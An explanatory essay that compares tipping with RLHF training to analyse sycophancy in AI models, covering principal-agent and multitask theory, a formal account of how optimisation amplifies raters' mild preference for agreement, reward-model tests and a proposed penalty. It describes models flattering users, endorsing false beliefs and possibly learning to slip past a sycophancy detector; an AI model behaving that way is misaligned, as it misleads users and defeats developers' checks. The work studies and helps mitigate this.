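# Tipping and AI sycophancy: what happens when an evaluator's satisfaction sets the reward

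## How tipping works and how AI models are trained on approval

A waiter who lives on tips has a reason to pour an extra-large glass of wine. The diner enjoys it and tips more, while the restaurant owner pays for the wine. Many owners like tipping because good service also raises the tip. But the tip depends on the diner's satisfaction, whether that comes from good service or from extra wine at the owner's expense.

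Companies that build AI models such as chatbots use a signal comparable to tips. They collect judgments about which answers people prefer and train the model to give such answers. Many of the resulting models flatter their users or go along with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. The resemblance suggests a common cause, in which an agent rewarded for satisfying the person it serves drifts towards pleasing that person at the expense of the work or the employer. "The waiter problem" is a convenient label for this drift, though not an established term in economics or AI research. Whether tipping predicts how chatbots behave depends on the details of each arrangement.

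### Why owners leave the judging to diners

Economists treat the waiter as an example of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who has his own interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Videbeck (2004), in *The Economics & Etiquette of Tipping*, casts the restaurant owner as the principal and the waiter as the agent. The owner could follow the waiter around all evening, but that would take a great deal of time. Anthony Gill, in an essay for AIER, a free-market research institute, adds that a manager who watched an employee constantly might as well do the job herself.

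Table service is harder to check than food or decor because the right service differs from table to table. One couple has theatre tickets and wants the bill quickly, while another wants the waiter to stay away. *Tips and Commissions* (Sisk and Gallick, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, points out that a waiter can shirk by giving too much service as well as too little. A waiter on a flat wage may not care how long a party occupies a table. If the owner orders him to clear tables faster, he may hurry people who came for a long dinner. Tips make his income depend on both how satisfied each customer is and how many he serves, so he has a reason to work out what each table wants.

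Tipping hands the job of monitoring waiters to customers, who see the service anyway. The owner pays a lower base wage, and the customer decides the rest. Since most people tip a percentage of the bill, waiters also earn more by selling more, which benefits the owner. Videbeck also describes a sorting effect, in which friendly people earn good tips and stay in the job, while grumpy people may find that the tips are not worth the effort of being friendly and leave.

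Azar (2003), in *Optimal Monitoring with External Incentives*, turned the argument into a small model. The waiter chooses a level of service quality, *s*. He receives a wage *w* and a basic tip *T₀* whatever he does. Each unit of quality brings him a further *T* from the diner and *μ* from the owner, who can hand out better shifts or threaten dismissal. Effort costs him *E₀ + E₂s²*, so good service becomes steadily harder to improve. He maximises

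*T₀ + Ts + w + μs − E₀ − E₂s²*

and the best he can do is *s = (T + μ) / 2E₂*. The diner's incentive *T* and the owner's incentive *μ* enter the answer in exactly the same way, so one can stand in for the other. When tips respond more strongly to quality, the owner in the model can usually spend less on monitoring, service still improves, and profits rise. Azar concludes that restaurants should want their customers to tip badly for bad service.

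The result depends on Azar's explicit assumption that the tip encourages what the firm also wants. The waiter in the model chooses only service quality, which both the diner and the owner want more of. He cannot please the diner at the owner's expense, for example by giving away wine.

There is also some evidence against the idea that tipping arose to save on monitoring. In *Who Do We Tip and Why?*, Azar split service into a personal part, such as friendliness, and a professional part. Customers can judge the personal part at once, but the professional part can be much harder to judge. For example, someone who hires an accountant may never learn that the accountant overlooked a way to lower the tax bill. Azar scored how well customers can monitor a worker as 10*p* + *m*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of quality that comes from the personal part and *m*, from 0 to 10, is how well customers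 can judge the professional part. Six judges supplied the ratings for 37 occupations. If tipping arose to save on monitoring, it should be more common where the score is high. After allowing for incomes and for the closeness between worker and customer, Azar found that it was less common there. Tipping was more common where workers earned little and customers felt close to them.

The dataset is thin, consisting of six people's impressions of 37 jobs. The result concerns where tipping took hold, so it doesn't show whether tips motivate the waiters who receive them. The distinction between the two parts of service is still useful, because a chatbot's user can also tell immediately whether an answer is friendly but often cannot tell whether it is correct.

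### In what sense tipping enforces itself

Tipping needs no inspector or contract. Azar (2020), in *The Economics of Tipping*, stresses that people tip voluntarily, without any legal obligation. The waiter knows roughly what diners like, the diner decides afterwards what the service was worth, and the owner doesn't measure it. Sisk and Gallick explain that this suits restaurants in particular because diners can't return a meal after eating it, and a rude waiter can ruin an evening on which they have already spent time and money. The tip lets diners hold back part of the price without arguing about the food.

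However, "self-enforcing" has a stricter meaning in economics. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) defines it to mean that each party decides alone whether to continue, without outside intervention, and stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. A regular diner could fit this definition, because leaving nothing saves him one tip but risks poor service on every later visit.

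Under Telser's rule, a traveller who will never return to a restaurant should not tip, because he has no future service to gain. Azar (2002) observes in *The Implications of Tipping for Economics and Management* that most such people tip anyway. Azar also reports a telephone survey in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked what most people would leave after satisfactory service on a $10 meal. The average answer was $1.28 for a restaurant the diner visits often and $1.27 for one in another city that the diner never expects to visit again. Other studies found that regulars tip more, but their tips were no more sensitive to service quality than other people's, which is odd if regulars tip to secure good service next time.

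A social norm keeps the traveller tipping. People who leave nothing feel embarrassed, guilty or unfair. *A Modeling Framework for Tipping in the Presence of a Social Norm* (Debo and Snitkovsky, 2025) models the norm as a loop in which the average tip in one period becomes the customary tip in the next, and anyone who tips less than is customary feels psychological discomfort. The loop settles into a stable custom. Tipping therefore sustains itself through social pressure and a wish to show appreciation, even though the one-time diner gains nothing material from it.

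The norm can also undo the incentive to provide good service, because a diner who tips to avoid embarrassment may leave the same amount whether the service was good or bad. Videbeck notes that the original principal-agent problem then returns. In Debo and Snitkovsky's model, tips are large when social pressure is strong, but they hardly depend on quality. They depend more on quality when the pressure is weak, but are then too small to be worth much effort. Restaurant studies have found only a weak link between tips and service quality.

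### What the waiter gains at other people's expense

A waiter who pours extra wine or adds a second scoop of ice cream to earn a bigger tip is giving away the owner's goods. If the larger pour costs the owner three dollars and adds one dollar to the tip, the waiter gains a dollar and the owner loses three. The diner, the only person in the room monitoring the waiter, has no reason to object. American proprietors once regarded tips as bribes for favours such as extra-large portions. Their attitude softened after Prohibition cut off their income from alcohol and tips became a welcome supplement to wages. *Tipping* (Azar, 2002) still lists "bribery-tipping" as one of six kinds of tip.

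A waiter can also give customers extra time. Kapoor (2020), in *Inefficient Incentives and Nonprice Allocations*, argues that the usual mix of tips and hourly wages in large restaurants can lead waiters to favour the quality of service over the number of customers served. On a busy night, this lengthens the queue and the owner loses business. Kapoor studied this in a field experiment that added a bonus for customer volume to the waiters' ordinary pay on days when demand exceeded capacity.

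Psychologists use the term ingratiation for using compliments, mimicry or agreement to be liked. In a field experiment by Weger (2023), servers who agreed with diners' opinions received higher tips. This flattery costs the restaurant owner nothing directly, but it can make the diner's experience worse. A waiter who can earn more by agreeing has less need to earn it by remembering the order. If he praises a poor choice from the menu, the diner gets a worse dinner.

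Tipping can also lead workers to give more attention to the customers who pay best. The waiters whom Sisk and Gallick interviewed knew their regulars well and classified them by the size of their tips. Big tippers could expect better service than average, and small tippers worse. In these cases the waiters based their effort on the tip they expected, which reverses the textbook account of customers basing the tip on the waiter's effort.

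A waiter's pay also depends on the size of the bill. Sisk and Gallick describe a waiter who earns $2 an hour in wages and serves four customers an hour, each of whom tips 15 per cent. If they all order Salisbury steak at $10, he makes $8 an hour, and if they all order lobster at $20, he makes $14 for the same work. Restaurants keep waiters from competing for customers with larger bills by giving each waiter a fixed group of tables and seating new customers in each group in turn.

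### How developers train a model on approval

The AI counterpart of the tip is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form it has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that can already answer questions and have it produce two answers to the same request.
2. A person reads both answers and picks the better one. Developers gather a large number of these choices.
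3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the common version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that about 88 per cent of people should choose A.
4. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

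Training uses a reward model because having people judge every answer would be slow and expensive. Once it has learned from people's choices, the reward model can score as many answers as training requires without anyone reading them. Optimisation pressure is how hard step 4 pushes the model towards high scores. A longer run or a weaker penalty increases it.

These steps don't record why a person picked an answer. One rater may choose an answer because it is correct and another because it is pleasant, but both choices enter the data in the same form. If raters favour agreeable answers even slightly, the reward model can learn to give points for agreement, and step 4 then makes the model agree more often. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF as a method by which models learn to optimise for human approval but not necessarily for truth or helpfulness. It credits Perez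 and colleagues (2022) with introducing sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF.

The roles line up as follows.

| Role | Restaurant | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Owner | Developer |
| Agent | Waiter | Model |
| Person served | Diner | User |
| Evaluator | Diner | User, paid rater or AI judge |
| Reward | Tip | Score |
| Cheap way to please | Extra wine, flattery | Praise, agreement |

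The comparison is inexact in places. For example, a model has no use for money, and the user may be the one harmed by a bad answer. The evaluator row needs more explanation because a diner both receives the service and sets the reward, whereas AI developers often separate these roles.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, draws on datasets with very different evaluators. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare two models' answers to their own questions, which is close to tipping. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. These crowdworkers may still like an agreeable tone, but they have less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's poem.

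An AI judge is even less like a diner leaving a tip. It is a language model that grades answers, typically against written criteria, so no person has to be pleased when an answer is scored. But the criteria can still favour pleasing answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a judge told to value supportiveness, empathy or social harmony may end up rewarding validation where the user needed correction.

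### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. A model is not being sycophantic when it agrees with a correct statement.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement by comparing the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the true answer *y\**. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, then *y = c = y\**, and the agreement is genuine. If the user believes the answer is 5 and the model agrees, then *y = c* but *y\** is 6, so the agreement is sycophantic. The paper treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour, which can accompany a right or wrong answer.

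Most requests have no *y\** to check against. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper from Duke University, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
- The response moves towards that cue, whether by agreeing, by praising without grounds or by leaving out a correction.
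- The move makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for instance because it accepts a false premise or drops a needed caveat.

By this test, a model is sycophantic if it abandons a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?", but not if it changes its answer in response to new evidence. A response can also be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for example when a model helps polish a business plan but doesn't mention the flaw that will make it fail. Politeness and warmth don't count as sycophancy, and neither does comforting someone who is grieving, as long as the model says nothing misleading.

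The definitions differ on borderline cases. Gushing praise before a correct sum counts as sycophantic praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, but Li and colleagues would count it only if it distorted the user's understanding. Their test also requires a good deal of judgment, and they have tried it on only 48 examples so far.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a similar distinction into an automated grader. It first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and then rates the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a response only when the model fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. It treats strongly challenging a valid claim as a separate error, called inappropriate pushback. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. Labelling the claim first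 matters because a model that often agrees with its users may be sycophantic, or its users may usually be right.

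## What economic and machine-learning theory predicts

In Azar's monitoring model, the waiter chooses only how well to serve, so a bigger incentive can only help the owner. Describing a waiter who can also pour extra wine requires a model with two activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard framework, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others. Incentive pay makes the agent work harder, but it also draws his attention towards whatever the pay depends on.

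Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

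### A waiter with two ways to earn a tip

A small restaurant version of the model shows when tips help the owner and when they hurt. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The waiter chooses an amount of service, *s*, and an amount of pleasing, *p*, such as extra wine. Together they cost him (*s*² + *p*²)/2 in effort, so each further unit of either is harder than the last. The diner tips *t*(*s* + *bp*). Here *t* is how strongly the tip responds to what the waiter does, and *b* is how much a unit of pleasing adds to the tip compared with a unit of service. The waiter maximises

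*t(s + bp) − (s² + p²)/2*

Each extra unit of service earns him *t* and costs him *s*, so he adds service until *s = t*. By the same reasoning, he does more to please the customer until *p = tb*.

Suppose each unit of service is worth 1 to the owner and each unit of pleasing costs the owner *k*. The owner's gain is *s − kp*, or *t*(1 − *kb*). If *b* is 0.8, the owner gains 0.6*t* when pleasing is cheap (*k* = 0.5) and loses 0.2*t* when the wine is expensive (*k* = 1.5). The owner breaks even at *k* = 1.25.

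The waiter behaves identically in both restaurants because *k* doesn't enter his calculation. The diners are equally content and tip the same amount, so an owner who looked only at the tips could not tell whether they were making or losing money for the restaurant. In this example, 39 per cent of what the waiter earns by his efforts comes from pleasing.

A larger *t* increases the owner's gain or loss but never turns one into the other. Azar's advice that restaurants should want customers to punish bad service therefore suits the owner with cheap wine, but the owner with expensive wine would do better if tips hardly depended on the waiter.

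The illustration treats the two activities as separate, so pouring wine takes no time away from service. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results assume instead that all tasks draw on one pool of attention. If the waiter's cost depends only on the total *s + p*, he puts all his effort into whichever activity pays better. He only serves when *b* is 0.8 and only pleases when *b* is 1.2, so a modest change in what diners reward can switch his behaviour completely.

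For cases in between, they derive a formula for the best bonus on a task that the principal can measure when a second task is impossible to measure. The bonus is

*B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂*

divided by a positive number that grows with measurement error and with the agent's dislike of risk. *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the principal of a little more of each task. *C₁₂* is how much harder one task becomes when the agent does more of the other, and *C₂₂* is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder on its own. When the tasks don't compete, *C₁₂* is zero and the principal can set the bonus as if the unmeasured task did not exist. The more they compete, the smaller the best bonus, and it can even be negative.

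In some cases the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without these, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. A bonus for punctuality would make the builder focus entirely on finishing on time. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the client asks, so it would not hold for a builder who did nothing unless paid for each task.

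Courtesy is hard to specify in a building contract, but a diner judges it immediately and rewards it with a tip. The diner can't see the owner's bill for wine. Which task a worker neglects therefore depends on who evaluates the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that principals can use rules where incentives work badly. For example, a restaurant owner could forbid free drinks. In the illustration, the owner could instead charge the waiter *tb* for each unit of pleasing, which would reduce *p* to zero and leave service unchanged, but someone would have to count the free drinks.

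Researchers have applied these ideas to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a flawed training reward to an incomplete contract. Complete contracts are routinely impossible to write, so economists don't blame every gap on bad drafting. The paper argues that AI researchers should likewise expect a lasting mismatch between rewards and human wishes, and design around it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly and stresses one advantage of the AI setting: the structure of the measure is unusually transparent. A developer can give a reward model two answers and compare the scores, while a restaurant owner can't observe a diner's *b* directly.

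### When diners tip out of habit

In the illustration, if half the diners leave the customary tip however the waiter behaves, and he can't tell which diners they are, the average *t* falls by half. He then provides half as much service and does half as much to please diners. The owner with cheap wine gains 0.3*t* instead of 0.6*t*, and the owner with expensive wine loses only 0.1*t*. Customary tipping therefore weakens the incentive to serve well and the waiter problem in the same proportion.

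Debo and Snitkovsky show how this can happen in a market where the firm also sets the price. In their model, a customer who feels no social pressure splits her surplus equally with the server. If she values the service at $60 and pays $40, she tips $10. Social pressure adds a minimum tip slightly below the customary one, and she leaves whichever amount is larger. Better service raises her voluntary tip but not the minimum, so the server gains nothing from extra effort when the norm is very strong.

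Removing the pressure helps, but the tipped server still supplies at most a quarter of the effort the firm would choose if it could dictate effort and had to pay for it. Suppose customers' valuations are spread evenly up to some maximum, *V*. The firm sets a price at which only people with valuations above *V*/2 buy. An extra unit of quality then adds *V*/4 to the average buyer's surplus, because the firm captures the rest through a higher price. The server receives half of that surplus, *V*/8, while the same unit would be worth at least *V*/2 to a firm that dictated effort. Effort in the model is proportional to the return, so the ratio of the two efforts is at most *V*/8 to *V*/2.

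These figures only roughly indicate the direction of effects, because the model doesn't match real tips closely. It produces tips of 25 per cent of the price with no social pressure and, in a numerical example, 75 per cent with very strong pressure, while Debo and Snitkovsky put the customary US tip at 20 per cent or somewhat above. The model also includes only one kind of server effort, covering friendliness and courtesy, so it can't represent a server who pleases diners at the firm's expense.

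They add that sharing tips among servers weakens the incentive further. If ten waiters pool their tips, each keeps a tenth of what his own effort brings in. By the same logic, pooling would also remove nine-tenths of his reason to give away wine.

However, a norm can prescribe a different tip for each level of service, as Azar models in *The Social Norm of Tipping*. In this model, the diner's best tip rises and falls with the norm, differing from it by a constant amount unless the tip reaches zero. If everyone believes that bad service deserves nothing, even a diner who only wants to avoid embarrassment gives the waiter a strong incentive. The value of *t* depends on how steeply the customary tip rises with service, which the restaurant studies try to measure.

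### Why an agent repeats the evaluator's opinion

A diner can see that extra wine is a favour, but sycophancy often consists of telling someone that he is right. A separate economic theory explains why agents do this. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The incentive arises because the firm has to reward effort somehow, so even a worker who is neither timid nor fond of the boss has it.

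The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know a number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can also estimate it, and does so more accurately by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only check the employee's report against his own estimate, so he pays more when the two are close. This works as long as the employee doesn't know the boss's estimate, because getting the number right is then the best way to come close to it. Once the employee can find out the boss's estimate, he can also earn more by working to find it out.

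An invented example shows how far this can distort a report. A manager asks an analyst how many sales an old advertising campaign produced. The analyst's data suggest 100 sales, with an error variance of 100. The manager has a private guess with an error variance of 400. A remark over lunch suggests that this guess is about 120, but the remark is unreliable and adds a variance of 500.

The remark has a total variance of 900 as evidence about sales, against 100 for the data, so an honest analyst gives it a tenth of the weight and reports 102. The remark and the data are equally good evidence about the manager's guess, each with a variance of 500, so an analyst who wants to match the guess gives the remark half the weight and reports 110. If the manager announces that he thinks the answer is 120, the analyst is paid most for reporting 120 and has no reason to look at any data.

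Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep their workers honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is similar, but it protects work on an unmeasured task rather than the truth of a report.

The trade-off depends on which contracts a firm can write. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

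Chatbot users also tend to reveal what they think, often in the question itself. This makes them more like the real bosses Hanson describes than the boss in the model. A rater who sees a user's opinion and judges the answer from the user's point of view can reward the chatbot for repeating that opinion.

The theory also predicts that the problem should be worst when the evaluator can't easily check the answer. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. A chatbot user who asks for a computer program will soon find out whether it runs, but one who asks whether a former partner treated them unfairly may never get a clear answer, so a flattering reply can keep looking like a good one. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning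 that the buyer can't judge its quality well even after receiving it.

### How training multiplies a small preference

Economic models explain why an agent would choose to please an evaluator. A language model can learn to please without such a motive, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs.

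The analysis starts with a prompt that contains a false belief and a model that sometimes agrees with the belief and sometimes corrects it. Training maximises average reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Here the penalty is 1/*β* times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so a larger *β* means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure.

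The best solution has a simple form. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e^(βr)*, where *r* is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Let *a* be the share of answers that agreed before training. Let *m₁* be the average of *e^(βr)* among the agreeing answers and *m₀* the average among the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

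*a·m₁ / (a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀)*

Subtracting *a* gives the change:

*a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / (a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀)*

Everything in this expression except *m₁ − m₀* is positive, so agreement increases exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*, that is, when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that the model agreed 30 per cent of the time before training, and that all agreeing answers receive one score and all correcting answers another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e^(0.5β)*.

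| Optimisation pressure *β* | Agreement scores 0.5 higher | Correction scores 0.5 higher | Agreement scores 0.5 higher, minus a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 96% | 1% | 30% |

In every row of the second column, raters have the same mild preference for agreement. At *β* = 4 the model agrees more often than the raters chose agreement, and at *β* = 8 it almost always agrees. Optimisation turns a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour by the model. In the third column, raters lean slightly towards correction, and the same effect works in the user's favour.

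For the waiter in the illustration, by contrast, each extra unit of service or pleasing takes more effort than the last, so doubling *t* doubles both and the mixture stays the same. Agreeing takes a language model no comparable effort. The KL penalty restrains the model instead, and developers decide how strong that penalty is.

Amplification also depends on the starting model, because the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is small when *a* is close to 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification practically disappears when a model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion. This holds under moderate pressure but not under strong pressure. With the same reward gap, a model that began by agreeing 1 per cent of the time would reach only 2.7 per cent at *β* = 2, but 36 per cent at *β* = 8.

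Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, so the gap between the two averages determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptional scores can dominate. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose that one correction in ten scores 2. From a base of 30 per cent, agreement rises to 42 per cent at *β* = 1, because agreeing answers score better on average. At *β* = 4 it falls to 7 per cent, because the corrections that score 2 now make up most of the answers.

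Swapping the two groups in the same calculation makes agreement fall to 21 per cent and then rise to 70 per cent. A developer who tested the model after light training would see sycophancy fall and could wrongly expect further training to reduce it more.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-*N* selection. The system writes *N* answers, scores them all and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. The model isn't trained further, but a larger *N* increases the pressure in much the same way as a larger *β*. In the extreme case where agreeing answers always outscore corrections, a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time would show the user an agreeing answer 76 per cent of the time when *N* is four. If corrections always scored higher, the figure would be under 1 per cent.

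### How raters' choices become rewards

Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap comes from people's choices in mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't by themselves favour agreement or correction. For each mixed pair, the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer can be converted to log-odds, as with the 62 per cent above. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap.

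Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still earn lower rewards on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 62 per cent of the time against corrections, while the tenth endorses something so plainly dangerous that only one rater in 200 prefers it to a correction. Agreement wins 56 per cent of these comparisons overall, but its average reward gap is about −0.09, because the tenth answer's large deficit outweighs the small advantages of the other nine. A survey showing that raters usually prefer agreement would not be enough to predict the effect of light training.

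When people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the result still holds if the tilt towards agreement is large compared with the reward model's errors. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, Shapira and colleagues' bound guarantees a positive gap in the 62 per cent example as long as the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than 4.4 percentage points on average. That standard is demanding, but the gap can be positive even when the reward model doesn't meet it.

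A bias towards agreement need not favour either side of a political or factual dispute. Raters might prefer responses that agree with the user both when one user praises a policy and when another condemns it. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement itself, and balancing the dataset between the two opinions won't remove this bias.

Customary tipping has only a partial counterpart here. A rater who has to choose between two answers can't reward both equally, as a customer who always tips 15 per cent would, but he can choose carelessly. If half the raters in the 62 per cent example picked at random, agreement would win 56 per cent of the time and the reward gap would shrink from about 0.5 to about 0.24. The rewards for accuracy would shrink as well. A developer who responded by doubling the optimisation pressure would restore most of the original effect.

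The theorems don't explain why raters would favour agreement. A supportive answer may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, agreeing with the user should not increase the reward unless the checker is faulty.

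### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often actual reward models favour agreement. They took questions from existing tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half and to be accurate in the rest. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

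Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

This also means that the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Suppose agreement has an advantage of 0.5 on 35 per cent of prompts and a disadvantage of 0.5 on the rest, and the model starts by agreeing 30 per cent of the time on both groups. Overall agreement falls to 28 per cent at *β* = 2, returns to 30 per cent at *β* = 4 and reaches 34 per cent at *β* = 8. An overall sycophancy score would hide most of the change, because at *β* = 8 the model agrees with nearly every false belief in the first group and almost none in the second.

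The 30 to 40 per cent figure is best treated as rough. The instruction to support the user probably also made the agreeing answers more encouraging in tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for warm or confident prose. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing with it does not affirm a false belief. The reward models are also small, and commercial developers often use larger private ones.

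In a further test, they sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, then applied best-of-*N* selection to a different language model. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often where correction did. This is partly true by construction, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners. But the sorting used answers that another model had written under instructions, so the test does show that the score gaps carry over to answers written without those instructions.

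They also found that the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. This matches the theory's account of amplification, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, and the resulting errors could strengthen or weaken the effect.

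### How large a penalty would cancel the effect

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract something from the score of each answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

*λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)*

The penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the worked example, it is 0.5 at every level of pressure, which cancels the reward gap and holds agreement at 30 per cent. The penalty keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Since all agreeing answers lose the same amount, the clearer and better-written ones keep their advantage over other agreeing answers.

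The penalty does not remove sycophancy that was there before training, so a model that began by endorsing 30 per cent of false beliefs will still endorse 30 per cent. It doesn't penalize agreement with true statements, because it applies only to prompts where the user is wrong. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single value for all such prompts, which limits agreement only on average. They did not train a model with either version, though other researchers have tried penalties of this kind.

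The method resembles charging the waiter for each extra pour, which again requires someone to count the pours. The developer needs one test for whether the user's belief is false and another for whether the answer endorses it. Both are difficult when users only imply their views and answers support them through emphasis or omission. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and a model trained to avoid detectable agreement may learn to support the user's false belief in ways the detector misses.

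## Restaurant studies of what tips reward

The restaurant illustration left open how large *t*, the tip's response to the waiter's efforts, and *b*, the relative reward for pleasing, are in practice. Researchers have looked for evidence on both in real restaurants. Some compare tips with the ratings diners give the service on their way out. Others have servers compliment, imitate or agree with some customers, and the researchers then check whether those customers tip more.

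### How closely tips follow service

*Tip Levels and Service* (Lynn, 2003) reports a review of 14 studies covering 2,645 dining parties at 21 American restaurants. The average correlation between service ratings and tips as a percentage of the bill was .11. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so service ratings accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in tip percentages.

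*A meta-analytic review of tipping compensation practices* (Banks, Woznyj and colleagues, 2018) combined 74 studies with 12,271 people and found that diners reward better service only slightly. After outliers were removed, the correlation between service quality and tip percentage was .15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Service quality still predicted tip percentage better than food quality, party size or how often the customer came.

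A waiter's incentive depends more on how much money better service brings in than on the correlation, because differences between generous and stingy diners largely average out over many tables. Lynn also describes a survey of 1,393 parties at 39 restaurants in Houston, in which one extra point on a five-point service scale was associated with tips about 1.5 percentage points higher, or about 75 cents on a $50 bill. At that rate, a waiter who served 20 such tables and improved every rating by a full point would earn about $15 on top of the $150 from 15 per cent tips.

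The low correlation makes the incentive hard to notice. A waiter would need records of about 650 tables to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11 in his own tips, by the usual standards of statistical testing.

People also tip for reasons unrelated to service. Goh (2022) lists five motives that Lynn proposed: getting good service in future, gaining social approval, fulfilling a duty, helping the server and rewarding service. People who tip to follow norms act mainly out of duty and a wish for approval. *Witnessing service workers being treated poorly inspires bigger tips, study finds* (University of Kansas) describes a study which found that sympathy can also raise tips.

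### Whether poor measurement explains the weak link

Lynn describes a test in which a more sensitive measure of service did not correlate more strongly with tips. Most people tick a number near the top of a rating scale, which makes it hard to tell good service from excellent service and could hide how strongly diners reward it. The test covered 396 parties at four restaurants in Ithaca, New York. Half rated the service on an ordinary scale. The rest wrote a row of Ls if they liked the service or Ds if they disliked it, with more letters for stronger feelings. The letters spread the ratings out more evenly, but their correlation with tips was .16, against .19 for the ordinary scale.

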